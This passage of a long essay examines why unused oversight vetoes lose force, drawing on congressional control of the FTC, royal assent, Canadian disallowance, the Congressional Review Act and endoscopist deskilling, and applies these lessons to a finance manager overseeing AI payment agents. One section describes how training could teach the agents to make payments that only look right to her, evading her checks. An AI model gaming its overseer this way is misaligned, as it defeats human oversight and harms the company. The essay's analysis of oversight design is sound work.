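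Another correspondent, Paul Chassy, had a simpler explanation for the caseload. He thought Robinson-Patman cases fell because a chairman left, and consumer protection cases fell because the FTC had turned to writing general rules. He also doubted the ADA ratings, since the new subcommittee chairman, Wendell Ford, had a low score but a good record on consumer protection. Weingast and Moran answered that the agency's internal habits couldn't explain why its mix of cases followed even small changes in the subcommittee from year to year. They compared the FTC to a firm building a factory, which has to take account of unions and the price of materials but still builds for profit.

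The political scientist Terry Moe criticized the theory more broadly in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an anonymous student summary that carries a warning about its accuracy, he argued that the theory shows how Congress might control an agency without showing that it does. He also thought Congress had weak means of punishing agencies. Cutting an agency's budget is an odd way to punish it for enforcing a law too little, new legislation is hard to pass, and the president, not Congress, makes the appointments. An agency must also satisfy several parties at once, including the White House, the budget office and both chambers of Congress.

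Moe argued that President Nixon turned the FTC from a source of jobs for political friends into an activist agency, and that Congress merely went along. The history supports him only in part. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* also credits Nixon's appointees with demanding change, but it lists congressional encouragement among the things that helped them, along with critical reports from the American Bar Association and Ralph Nader's researchers. Moe also considered the statistical results spurious. A second set of student notes, Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, mentions serious problems with the 1983 statistics and says that Weingast and Moran redid them with a colleague, Calvert, in 1986. So the original estimates are weak evidence by themselves.

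Later research supports a weaker claim. *A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Coate, 2002) studied mergers that the FTC reviewed between 1983 and 2000. The results fit a model in which the president sets the agenda within the range of policies that Congress will accept. A new Congress or a new president could change merger policy but didn't necessarily do so. Congress's role resembles that of an overseer with a veto, who limits a choice that someone else makes.

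Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020) found in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* that antitrust regulators treated merging firms more favourably if they were from the districts of powerful members of the oversight committees. To help isolate the cause, they used events that changed firms' ties to politicians for reasons that seemed unrelated to the mergers. This is better evidence of influence than a shared trend would be, because a change in public mood would not favour only firms in those districts.

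Weingast and Moran warned that an agency can faithfully follow a committee that represents Congress badly. Similarly, if the manufacturer's staff avoid whatever the finance manager dislikes, they may avoid a good supplier because its salesman once insulted her.

In Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, which again raises the question of how the agency responds to several masters. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes this as a fundamental change in the relationship between the president and independent commissions. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will presumably have more reason to anticipate his reaction and less to worry about a congressional subcommittee's, even if the subcommittee keeps all its powers.

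### Patrols and alarms

An overseer can use its power only after learning that something is wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished police patrols from fire alarms. On patrol, a committee examines some of an agency's decisions itself, looking for violations. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what the agency is doing and to complain, and it steps in when they do. Fire alarms take less of the committee's time and effort, and a quiet committee may be relying on them rather than neglecting its duties.

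But alarms work only if somebody is worse off, notices it, knows that the agency is responsible, and has enough reason to complain. The undertakers the FTC investigated certainly knew about it, while a family that overpaid for a funeral might never find out. An FTC that was too harsh on undertakers would therefore hear more complaints than one that was too lenient.

The overseer must also respond, at least sometimes. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures designed in advance reduce the need for legislators to intervene, but work only if legislators occasionally do. In Moe's view, Congress answers only the alarms that attract political attention. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies and also respond when dissatisfied groups complain.

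The manufacturer has alarms for only some mistakes. A supplier who is paid late will phone, but one who was paid twice may keep quiet, and a forger certainly will. A firm that lost an order because the agents habitually prefer its rival cannot know why. So if the finance manager hears no complaints, she can be fairly confident that the agents pay on time, but she has learned almost nothing about fraud or dependence on one supplier. She has to patrol for those, for example by checking a random sample of payments each week.

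Whether Congress appears silent also depends on what researchers measure. MacDonald (2023) found that one congressional committee devoted a shrinking share of its non-legislative hearings to overseeing the bureaucracy. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used broader data and concluded that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

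### Agents with nothing to lose

A congressional committee can damage an FTC official's budget, career and reputation, but the payment agents have none of these. They consider the manager's wishes only as far as their training, their instructions or the information they receive makes them. If nobody has told them about her, her veto can't change what they propose, although it may still influence the engineers and the purchasing staff.

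The company can give the agents something like the ability to anticipate her cancellations. It can write into their instructions what she would cancel, or engineers can train them to avoid the kinds of payment she has cancelled before. Training would have no recent examples to use, because she has cancelled nothing in fourteen months. It would also reward the agents for every payment she lets through, including the bad ones she fails to notice. If she misses most forgeries, the agents would learn to send payments that look right to her, whether or not they are. Human officials have a similar incentive, because the club punishes only what the committee discovers.

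Anyone studying Congress has only one FTC to examine, and presidents, lobbyists and public opinion were all acting on it at once. The company can run two copies of its agents on the same thousand invoices and mention the manager's veto in only one copy's instructions. If both copies make the same payments, the mention has no effect. If the payments differ, the company can see which ones her veto prevents without being used. The comparison covers only the effect of the instructions, because both copies would share anything the agents had learned in training.

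Even if the two copies do pay differently, one could still argue that the engineers have control. They decided that the agents should take the finance manager's wishes into account, and they could end this by deleting a few lines, perhaps without telling her. The agents may also be following the engineers' idea of what a finance manager wants. If a more lenient manager replaced her and the agents went on making the same payments, then her wishes never guided them.

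The opposing argument is that people can build the means of carrying out someone's wishes without deciding what those wishes are. The engineers who design a car's steering don't choose where it goes. The senators who joined the subcommittee in 1977 hadn't created the committee system or written the FTC's founding law, but nobody would credit the people who did with the decisions of 1979. If the manager decides on Monday that no new supplier should receive more than €10,000 before somebody has phoned them, and the agents hold back such payments on Tuesday, the control seems to be hers.

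The second argument seems better when the manager's current wishes reach the agents, and the first when the engineers wrote down her wishes once and nobody has updated them. Even when her current wishes do reach the agents, her control is insecure, because someone else can stop that from happening. The company can reduce this risk by requiring her consent before anyone edits the lines that convey her wishes. A congressional committee has more protection, because it can cut an agency's budget whether or not the agency's staff want to listen. The manager still has her cancel button, but how much it protects her depends on her catch rate.

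### A threat nobody has seen carried out

Anticipation depends on what people believe the overseer would do. Suppose an official would gain b from a project that the committee dislikes, thinks there is a probability q that the committee would notice and punish it, and would lose s if it did. An official who cares only about the gain and the loss will go ahead when b is greater than q × s. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the threat works as long as the official puts q above 10 per cent. If q falls to 5 per cent, the threat fails, although the committee's powers have not changed. This is why credibility matters so much in Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State*, which treats congressional oversight as working largely through an implicit threat of sanctions.

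Time alone needn't lower q. Suppose a newcomer thinks the committee is equally likely to be alert, and punish four offences in five, or inattentive, and punish none. If nobody offends, the newcomer learns nothing from the silence. But if a colleague offends and goes unpunished, the newcomer's probability that the committee is alert falls from one half to one in six, and after a second unpunished offence it is about 4 per cent. So a veto can go on deterring people for years if nobody tests it, but will deter hardly anyone once it has visibly failed twice.

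The people who remember the last intervention also retire. Nobody at the manufacturer has ever seen the manager cancel a payment, so new staff can judge her authority only by her job title. The company plants forged invoices to measure her catch rate. If it told staff afterwards which ones she had stopped, they could see the veto work without any real supplier losing money.

The agents won't forget an instruction the way people forget a warning, but it can still lose its effect. If they also use past payments as a guide, they will find one line about the manager's wishes and thousands of precedents in which the payment went out. The model's supplier may also replace it with a newer one, which may treat the same line differently. The FTC stayed the same when its congressional subcommittee changed, so its actions no longer matched what the subcommittee wanted. Here the agents would change instead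 of the manager, so the company would have to repeat its comparison after each replacement.

The people around the agents also change. If the engineers who kept payments to new suppliers small leave, their successors may raise the limit because nobody remembers her ever objecting to anything.

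## Royal assent and Canadian disallowance: vetoes that fell out of use

Fourteen months is a short time for a veto to go unused compared with some constitutional vetoes, which nobody has used for generations. These offer the longest record of what happens to unused powers. A few became unusable although nobody repealed them. Others were used again after decades, which surprised people who had thought them obsolete.

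### Queen Anne's refusal

A bill that has passed both Houses of the British Parliament becomes law when the monarch assents to it. The monarch can legally refuse, but the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill for settling the militia in Scotland. Her ministers wanted her to refuse, because a French fleet was trying to land the exiled Stuart claimant in Scotland and they no longer wanted to arm Scots who might join him.

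Parliament has never abolished the monarch's power to refuse assent, but a convention now prevents its use. In *Conventions in Court*, Vermeule describes a convention as an unwritten but obligatory constitutional custom. One of his main examples is the Queen's practice of acting only on her ministers' advice.

Three centuries of assent to every bill are not enough to establish a convention, since monarchs might simply have liked every bill. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings suggested three questions to tell a convention from a habit: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. Royal assent easily meets these tests, since monarchs and ministers both accept the rule and its reason is that an elected Parliament should make the law. The finance manager's fourteen months without a cancellation would not,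 because nobody thinks she is obliged to let payments through.

Refusing royal assent remained conceivable for a surprisingly long time. The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. Yet in 1913 and 1914 Conservative politicians urged George V to refuse assent to the Irish Home Rule bill, and he took the idea seriously enough to raise it with his prime minister before eventually signing. A refusal would probably have brought down the government and turned the next election into a vote on the monarchy, consequences that Queen Anne never had to consider.

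### How silence becomes a rule

The habit of not using a veto probably becomes a rule because other people come to rely on it. The veto goes unused for a while, perhaps because nothing calls for it, and people start making plans that assume it will stay unused. A government promises voters a law without asking whether the monarch likes it, and a purchasing department promises suppliers their money by Friday. After that, a veto disrupts those plans as well as stopping a bad decision, and the people who made them feel wronged. The holder then has to defend using the power at all, as well as her view of the particular case.

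In the simplest version, an overseer uses her veto when the harm it would prevent is greater than its cost to her. Suppose a cancellation costs about €2,000 in delay and argument in the manager's first year, and €20,000 by her sixth, because two departments have by then built their schedules around uninterrupted payments. She would stop a forged invoice for €8,000 in the first year and let it through in the sixth, even though her cancel button still works and she may be as good as ever at spotting forgeries. Each payment she lets through for this reason extends the time since her last veto, which raises the cost of the next one.

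In the FTC case, the danger was that officials would stop believing the committee's threat. Here the overseer has good reason not to act, and anyone who suspects this is correct.

A veto also prevents less harm if somebody else starts catching the same mistakes, so its holder has less reason to use it. This seems to be much of what happened in Canada.

### Canada's power to strike out provincial laws

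Canada's constitution of 1867 requires each province to send its new laws to the governor general. The federal cabinet then has one year to disallow, or annul, any of them. The Department of Justice Canada's *Memorandum on Dominion Power of Disallowance of Provincial Legislation* (1937) traces the power to a conference at Quebec in October 1864, which adopted it on Oliver Mowat's motion. As premier of Ontario, Mowat later fought the federal government when it disallowed his province's laws on the use of rivers.

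The power's supporters expected governments to use it rarely. The memorandum quotes John Sanborn, who in the 1865 debates called it "not an ordinary power to be commonly resorted to." An opponent, A. A. Dorion, predicted that the losing side in a provincial parliament would ask its friends in the federal government to disallow laws the local majority wanted.

Federal governments used disallowance often at first, and then less and less. The legal scholar Richard Albert counted 65 disallowed laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943, as Dalwood (2024) reports in *Original Powers*. These counts average about 2.2, 1.3 and 0.7 a year. Their total of 112 matches the figure in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance*. Dalwood also repeats another source's total of 121, which looks like 112 with two digits swapped.

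The federal cabinet disallowed some provincial laws because it considered them unconstitutional, others because they were contrary to federal policy, and others because they offended "reason, justice and natural equity". According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's Anti-Religious Symbols Act* (2019), disallowance declined as later prime ministers refused to use it when the courts could decide whether the province had the right to pass the law. Courts could do part of the same job, and leaving it to them avoided a quarrel with the province.

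By early 1937 the power of disallowance seemed to be falling out of use. Forsey (1938), in *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent*, writes that it had not been used since 1924. On 30 March 1937 the justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, told the House of Commons that he did not think the central government could exercise the power "in a federation such as this". On 17 August his government disallowed three Alberta Acts.

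Lapointe had spoken about disallowance in general, when he faced no law that he badly wanted to stop. Alberta's Social Credit government, which took office in 1935, then passed such laws as it tried to take control of credit away from the banks. In June 1938 the cabinet disallowed two more Alberta Acts. The Press' *Two Alberta Acts Disallowed* (1938) reported Prime Minister Mackenzie King's reason, that both violated the federal government's sole jurisdiction over finance. The power had survived thirteen years without use and a minister's public disavowal.

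In 1938, the Supreme Court of Canada considered, among other questions, whether disallowance was "still a subsisting power" and whether any limits applied to it. According to Dalwood, the court answered that the power survived and that its only formal limits were the procedures in the constitution's text. The court's *Canada Law Reports* (1939) show that an appeal to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, received permission to proceed on 10 May 1938 but was withdrawn on 16 June. The Supreme Court's opinion therefore stood.

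The power fell out of use despite a legal victory. The cabinet last used it in 1943, against an Alberta law that restricted land dealings with "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, members of a pacifist Christian community. In 1971 the federal government was willing to give it up as part of the Victoria Charter, a package of constitutional changes that Quebec rejected. The major constitutional reform of 1982 kept the power. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019) suggests that a government might still use it to prevent a province from seceding illegally, but otherwise considers its use extremely unlikely.

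People have nevertheless called on the federal government to use disallowance again. In 2019 some Canadians wanted it to disallow Quebec's Bill 21, which bars teachers and certain other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, but it did not. In April 2024, 81 years after a federal cabinet last disallowed a law, Dalwood proposed using the power against provincial laws on transgender young people.

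Dalwood's proposal depends on a peculiarity of Canadian law, the notwithstanding clause. Part of the 1982 reform, the clause lets a legislature override certain rights for a time and so prevents the courts from striking the law down. She accepts that the federal government should leave a law alone if someone can challenge it in court. But if the province has used the clause to prevent that, she argues, the old veto is the only check left.

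This is a good argument for the veto's usefulness, because one reason for letting it lapse was that the courts could do the job. It is a weaker answer to the political difficulty of using the veto. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg, whom Dalwood quotes, held that modern ideas of democratic responsibility leave no room for the power, since a province can reply that its own voters should judge its policies. Dalwood answers that minorities can't protect themselves by voting and that all Canadians elect the federal government. She may be right, but a prime minister would still have to win that argument in the province concerned, and few living people remember the power being used.

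### Whether a written power can lapse

Lawyers use the word desuetude for the lapse of a rule through long disuse. The most relevant theory here is Albert's, in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, that a written constitutional rule can stop binding politicians while its text stays the same. On his account, which Dalwood sets out in detail, this requires a significant time, conscious non-use and public repudiation. A power that everyone has forgotten hasn't lapsed in his sense, because nobody has decided against it.

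Albert thinks disallowance meets the test because its long disuse created expectations that became a convention, and the political consequences of breaking that convention would now be intolerable. The power remains "theoretically useable".

Dalwood objects that people can appeal to a constitution's text when they think current practice has gone wrong, and that a theory of lapse would take this away from them. In her view, a written provision never lapses. She also denies that politicians have repudiated disallowance as firmly as Albert's test requires. In the negotiations before 1982, both sides knew that repeal was possible, but they kept the power. She cites the political scientist Peter Russell, who wrote that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau withdrew his offer to abolish disallowance when the provinces insisted on a legislative override of rights.

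Her history is a real difficulty for Albert, though perhaps not a decisive one. It shows that the federal government wanted to keep the power, but not that it was prepared to use it. A government may keep a power it never expects to use again, particularly if the other side wants it to give that power up.

The notwithstanding clause is a more awkward case for Albert. In *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause*, he described it as stuck between illegitimacy and desuetude, and in 2018 he published a chapter called *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause—and How to Revive It*. Quebec used the clause for Bill 21 the following year, and Saskatchewan used it in 2023 for a law on pupils' names and pronouns. The chapter's title shows he thought revival was possible. But if a rule can lapse and return within a few years, calling it lapsed may mean little more than that nobody currently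 wants to use it.

American scholars also disagree about whether practice can settle which branch of government holds a power. Issacharoff and Morrison, in *Constitution by Convention*, argue that long-standing arrangements help determine what the law is, and sometimes settle it. Prakash, in *Against Constitution by Convention*, replies that practice can't amend a constitution, and that politicians who take powers nobody gave them shouldn't gain a right to those powers by persisting. *"Institutional Settlement" in a Provisional Constitutional Order* suggests that the unwritten parts of a constitution are provisional. This view fits the Canadian events of 1937 best, because everyone treated the question as settled until August, when a government with a strong enough motive reopened it.

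### Rules that Congress began to overturn

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the US Congress cancel a new rule made by a federal agency. Both chambers must pass a resolution against the rule, and the president must sign it unless Congress can override his veto. The number of rules that Congress has cancelled in this way has changed abruptly:

| Period | Rules cancelled |
|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 |
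| 2001 | 1 |
| 2002–2016 | 0 |
| 2017 | 15 |
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019–2020 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2022–2024 | 0 |
| 2025 | at least 16 |

The Act was still usable in 2016, though Congress had not overturned a rule with it for fifteen years. A president rarely signs a resolution against his own administration's rules, and Barack Obama vetoed all five that reached him in 2015 and 2016. The real opportunity comes when the White House changes party and the new president's party also controls Congress, because the Act then allows the new Congress to reconsider rules from the old administration's last months. This happened in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and Congress used the Act every time except in 2009, its only missed opportunity in those fifteen years.

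Congress cancelled one rule in 2001 and fifteen in 2017, a difference that opportunity doesn't explain. Part of the explanation is probably that the Act is easy to use. The Senate can pass a resolution by a simple majority after limited debate, so the minority can't block it by talking, and the alternative is often a new rulemaking that takes years. Once members saw how easily the Act worked, they began to use it more widely. The rule that Congress cancelled in 2018 was guidance on car loans issued in 2013. In 2025 it cancelled three federal waivers that let California set its own vehicle standards, although the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the waivers were not rules under the Act.

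### The dismissal of an Australian prime minister

Australia's constitution says that ministers hold office during the pleasure of the governor-general, who represents the monarch. By convention, governors-general act on the prime minister's advice, and from federation in 1901 until 1975 none had dismissed a prime minister. In October 1975 the Senate, where the opposition had enough votes to block the budget, refused to pass it until the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, called an election. Without the budget, the government was going to run out of money. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister.

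Kerr gave Whitlam no warning because he feared Whitlam would ask the Queen to dismiss him first. Fraser was ready to take office and advise an election. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon, the House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, and Kerr dissolved both chambers. Fraser won the December election by a wide margin.

After 74 years without use, the power worked within hours, but Kerr suffered for using it. Protesters followed him for the rest of his term, he left office early, in 1977, and he spent much of his retirement abroad. No governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since. Kerr proved that the power existed but did not make it easier for his successors to use. The US Congress did make its veto easier to use by using it, because individual members faced few personal consequences for a vote that their whole party supported.

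### Why some powers came back

Allies mattered in every revival. Kerr had Fraser and the Senate, the new majorities in Congress had a president of their own party, and Lapointe was part of a cabinet that agreed with him. George V would have needed ministers willing to defend a refusal, but his own ministers had written the bill. This requirement became explicit in Canada in the 1870s, when the justice minister Edward Blake argued that a governor general who wanted to disallow a law must find ministers who would take responsibility for advising disallowance. Practice followed his view.

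A clear procedure seems to do less than one might expect to keep a veto in use. Disallowance has one of the clearest procedures in any constitution, with a one-year deadline and a single cabinet order, but it has not been used since 1943. The Australian constitution, by contrast, gives little guidance about when a governor-general may dismiss a government. The Congressional Review Act's procedure helps mainly by taking away the minority's usual means of delay, which makes a rule politically easier to overturn.

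It also matters whether anyone else can do what the veto does. Canadian governments could leave unconstitutional laws to the judges, and a British government can drop a bill it no longer wants. Kerr's defenders say nobody else could have broken the deadlock, but his critics reply that the money had not yet run out and a senator might have given way. Because these cases are few and all famous, they can suggest which conditions matter but not how much.

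### A company's right to halt its agents

Suppose the manufacturer's rules also give the finance manager a written right to halt all the payment agents at once. As with disallowance in 1938, the right probably doesn't lapse just because nobody has used it. The board can remove any doubt by restating the right at its next meeting, which is far easier than amending a constitution. But the board can delete the right just as easily, and the manager has no equivalent of the Supreme Court to ask for an opinion.

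The situation is different if an outside firm runs the agents and the right to halt them is in a contract. In many legal systems, a party that keeps failing to use a contractual right can lose it, at least for a time, if the other side has reasonably relied on its silence. Contracts therefore often state that failing to use a right does not give it up, though courts don't always enforce these clauses. The company would be wise to include one and, more importantly, to confirm to the firm in writing now and then that the company may stop the agents at any time.

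The agents pose less of a problem than a provincial government would. They have no sense that a custom has been broken, and if the manager can halt them herself with a technical switch, it works whether or not anyone thinks she should have used it. If she has to ask the IT department to stop them, she needs people to accept her authority, just as Kerr depended on the civil service to obey Fraser. Her colleagues will also have made plans that rely on uninterrupted payments, in addition to the business cost of the stoppage.

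The manager could have the same fear of dismissal as Kerr. If the head of purchasing can have her moved to another job, she has a reason to act without warning or not to act at all. A rule that only the board may remove her, and that the board must hear her reasons for a halt before judging the decision, would give her the kind of ally that George V lacked.

The company can also make halts less disruptive and less contentious by making them routine. If the agents stop for an hour on the first Monday of every quarter, suppliers and colleagues will plan for it, and an unscheduled halt will seem less like an attack. Written rules for when to halt help in a similar way. A manager who halts the agents because three suppliers changed their bank details in one day is applying a rule that everybody has read, so she doesn't also have to defend her judgment, as she would if she had acted on a hunch.

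Making a halt too easy is risky, as Congress's use of the Congressional Review Act on the California waivers suggests. A manager could stop the agents to win an argument about which steel supplier to use. The company could deal with this by letting her halt the agents immediately for any reason but requiring the board's consent to keep them halted for more than, say, two days.

The courts' part in Canada suggests another risk for the company. If the bank improves its fraud checks, the manager will have fewer reasons to use her veto, and her colleagues may come to see it as outdated. But the bank doesn't check whether the company is becoming dependent on one supplier, and it could change its service without consulting her. The company should put in writing which mistakes only she can stop, while nobody is arguing about a particular halt. If she has ever told a meeting that she would never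 really stop the agents, as Lapointe told the Commons about disallowance, she should probably ask for a correction to the minutes.

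## Endoscopists and visual search: losing the ability to notice

A veto can keep its legal force and its supporters and still fail because its holder doesn't notice when she needs it. The finance manager's cancel button helps only if she recognizes that an invoice is forged. Doctors who search the bowel for growths have a similar problem, and researchers have begun to measure how well these doctors search after getting used to software that helps them.

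### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates get fewer cancers later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. The centres were in a trial where the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those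 from the three months before the software arrived.

Before, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, so they may have missed growths in about 39 people. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

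On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than the 22.4 per cent without it but no better than the doctors had managed before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it had already got worse. A company could likewise overestimate the benefit of software flags if it compared a manager's catch rate with and without them after she had relied on them for a year.

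Other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each one spent inspecting the bowel. Detection rates fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance after an unusually good spell. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and no fewer cancers, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare in the study to be sure.

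### The criticisms and a Norwegian trial

In a press release on Scimex, a science news site, Omer Ahmad of University College London calls the Polish study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) think this reading is incomplete. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they suggest that doctors who can count on the software may scan each frame less closely and put the effort into exposing blind spots or judging what they find. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They may be right, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

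In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and aren't counted in the detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori agreed in their reply that the loss could be larger for these lesions, because spotting them takes more mental effort. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it.

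*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists together performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's share changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

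Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. But the Norwegian finding of "no deskilling" does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from about 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues make the same point about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

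One study found a fall and two did not, and none could rule out the other result. A hospital could reasonably take the risk seriously without treating it as established.

### Missing what is rarely there

Psychologists have much stronger evidence that people also fail to notice things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent and were much quicker to decide that nothing was there.

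People may do far worse at even lower frequencies. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

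*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed about the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but Caruso and colleagues expect future experiments to find a shift in the same direction.

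An invented example shows how much a shift like this can matter. Suppose the manager gives each invoice a suspicion score. Genuine invoices average 0 and forged ones 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If she cancels everything above 1.25, she misses about 11 per cent of forgeries and wrongly cancels about 11 per cent of genuine payments. If she raises her threshold to 2.25 but is still just as good at telling the two apart, she wrongly cancels only about 1 per cent of genuine payments but misses 40 per cent of forgeries.

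Raising the threshold even makes sense if she only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. When a share p of invoices is forged, the best threshold for this is 1.25 + ln((1 − p)/p)/2.5. If one invoice in 100 is forged, the threshold is about 3.1, and she misses about 72 per cent of the forgeries. The best threshold is 1.25 again only if missing a forgery costs 99 times as much as cancelling a good payment. A company that criticizes her for every wrongly delayed payment and seldom learns about the forgeries she misses is teaching her to use the higher threshold.

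### Better agents, fewer catches

As the agents improve, fewer payments deserve a veto, and the manager becomes more likely to miss each one that does. Suppose the agents make 20,000 payments a year and 1 per cent of them are bad. If she catches 92 per cent of those, 16 of the 200 bad payments get through. The company then improves its agents so that only one payment in 1,000 is bad. If her catch rate falls to 27 per cent, as the players' did with the rarest items, about 15 of the 20 bad payments get through, and the company loses almost as much money as before.

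The catch rates come from a game, and the real ones could be quite different. The example could also overstate the manager's catch rate, because the forgeries that improved agents still accept are probably the most convincing ones. Either way, a company can't assume that her catch rate will stay the same when it upgrades the agents.

### Fading skill and falling attention

An overseer who misses a forgery may have lost the skill to recognize one, or she may still have the skill but not be using it. Attention here includes several things that psychologists separate, such as how long someone looks, how much evidence they demand and whether their mind is on the task. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. It attributes most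 of the misses to mind wandering, which is a little hard to reconcile with a steady shift in how much evidence searchers demand. Both could be at work, since a bored searcher may look less carefully and also expect to find nothing.

The two kinds of loss lead to different predictions about the manager:

| | Her skill has faded | Her attention has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A test she knows about, with half the invoices forged | She misses many | She misses few |
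| Forgeries hidden in her ordinary work | She misses many | She misses many |
| When the loss begins | Gradually, as she goes without practice | Soon after forgeries become rare |
| What long experience does | Delays the loss | Gives little protection |
| Remedy that fits | Handling invoices without the agents | Planted forgeries, rotation |

*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a similar test on radiologists. Researchers slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their ordinary work but did better in the session, which suggests that they had the skill all along.

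The fall in the Polish study also looks more like a loss of attention than a loss of skill, although Budzyń and colleagues called it deskilling. A skill practised for 28 years is unlikely to fade in three months, especially if the doctor still uses it in half their work. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They mention an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on, which Levartovsky and Kopylov read as a sign that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching. If that habit continues when the software is off, doctors would miss growths that they could still recognize.

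### Practice without the AI

Both letters about the Polish study recommend that doctors sometimes work without the AI to keep their skills from fading. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to track doctors' results with and without it separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to search well. Neither letter reports a test of these proposals.

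The Polish centres had in effect already tried something similar, since their doctors worked without AI on randomly chosen dates. The fall appeared in that work, so if the AI caused it, regular practice with the software off didn't prevent it. That makes sense if the problem was attention, because a doctor who has stopped searching actively may not start again on a day without AI. In Norway, the doctors had worked without AI for a long time by the end and showed no clear loss, but nobody knows whether they had lost anything in the first place.

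The manager probably needs the practice more than the doctors do. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera, looks at the screen and decides what to cut out, whereas the manager no longer matches invoices at all. If she processed a hundred by hand every month, she would at least keep up with what ordinary invoices look like, which she needs to know to spot an unusual one.

### Planted cases

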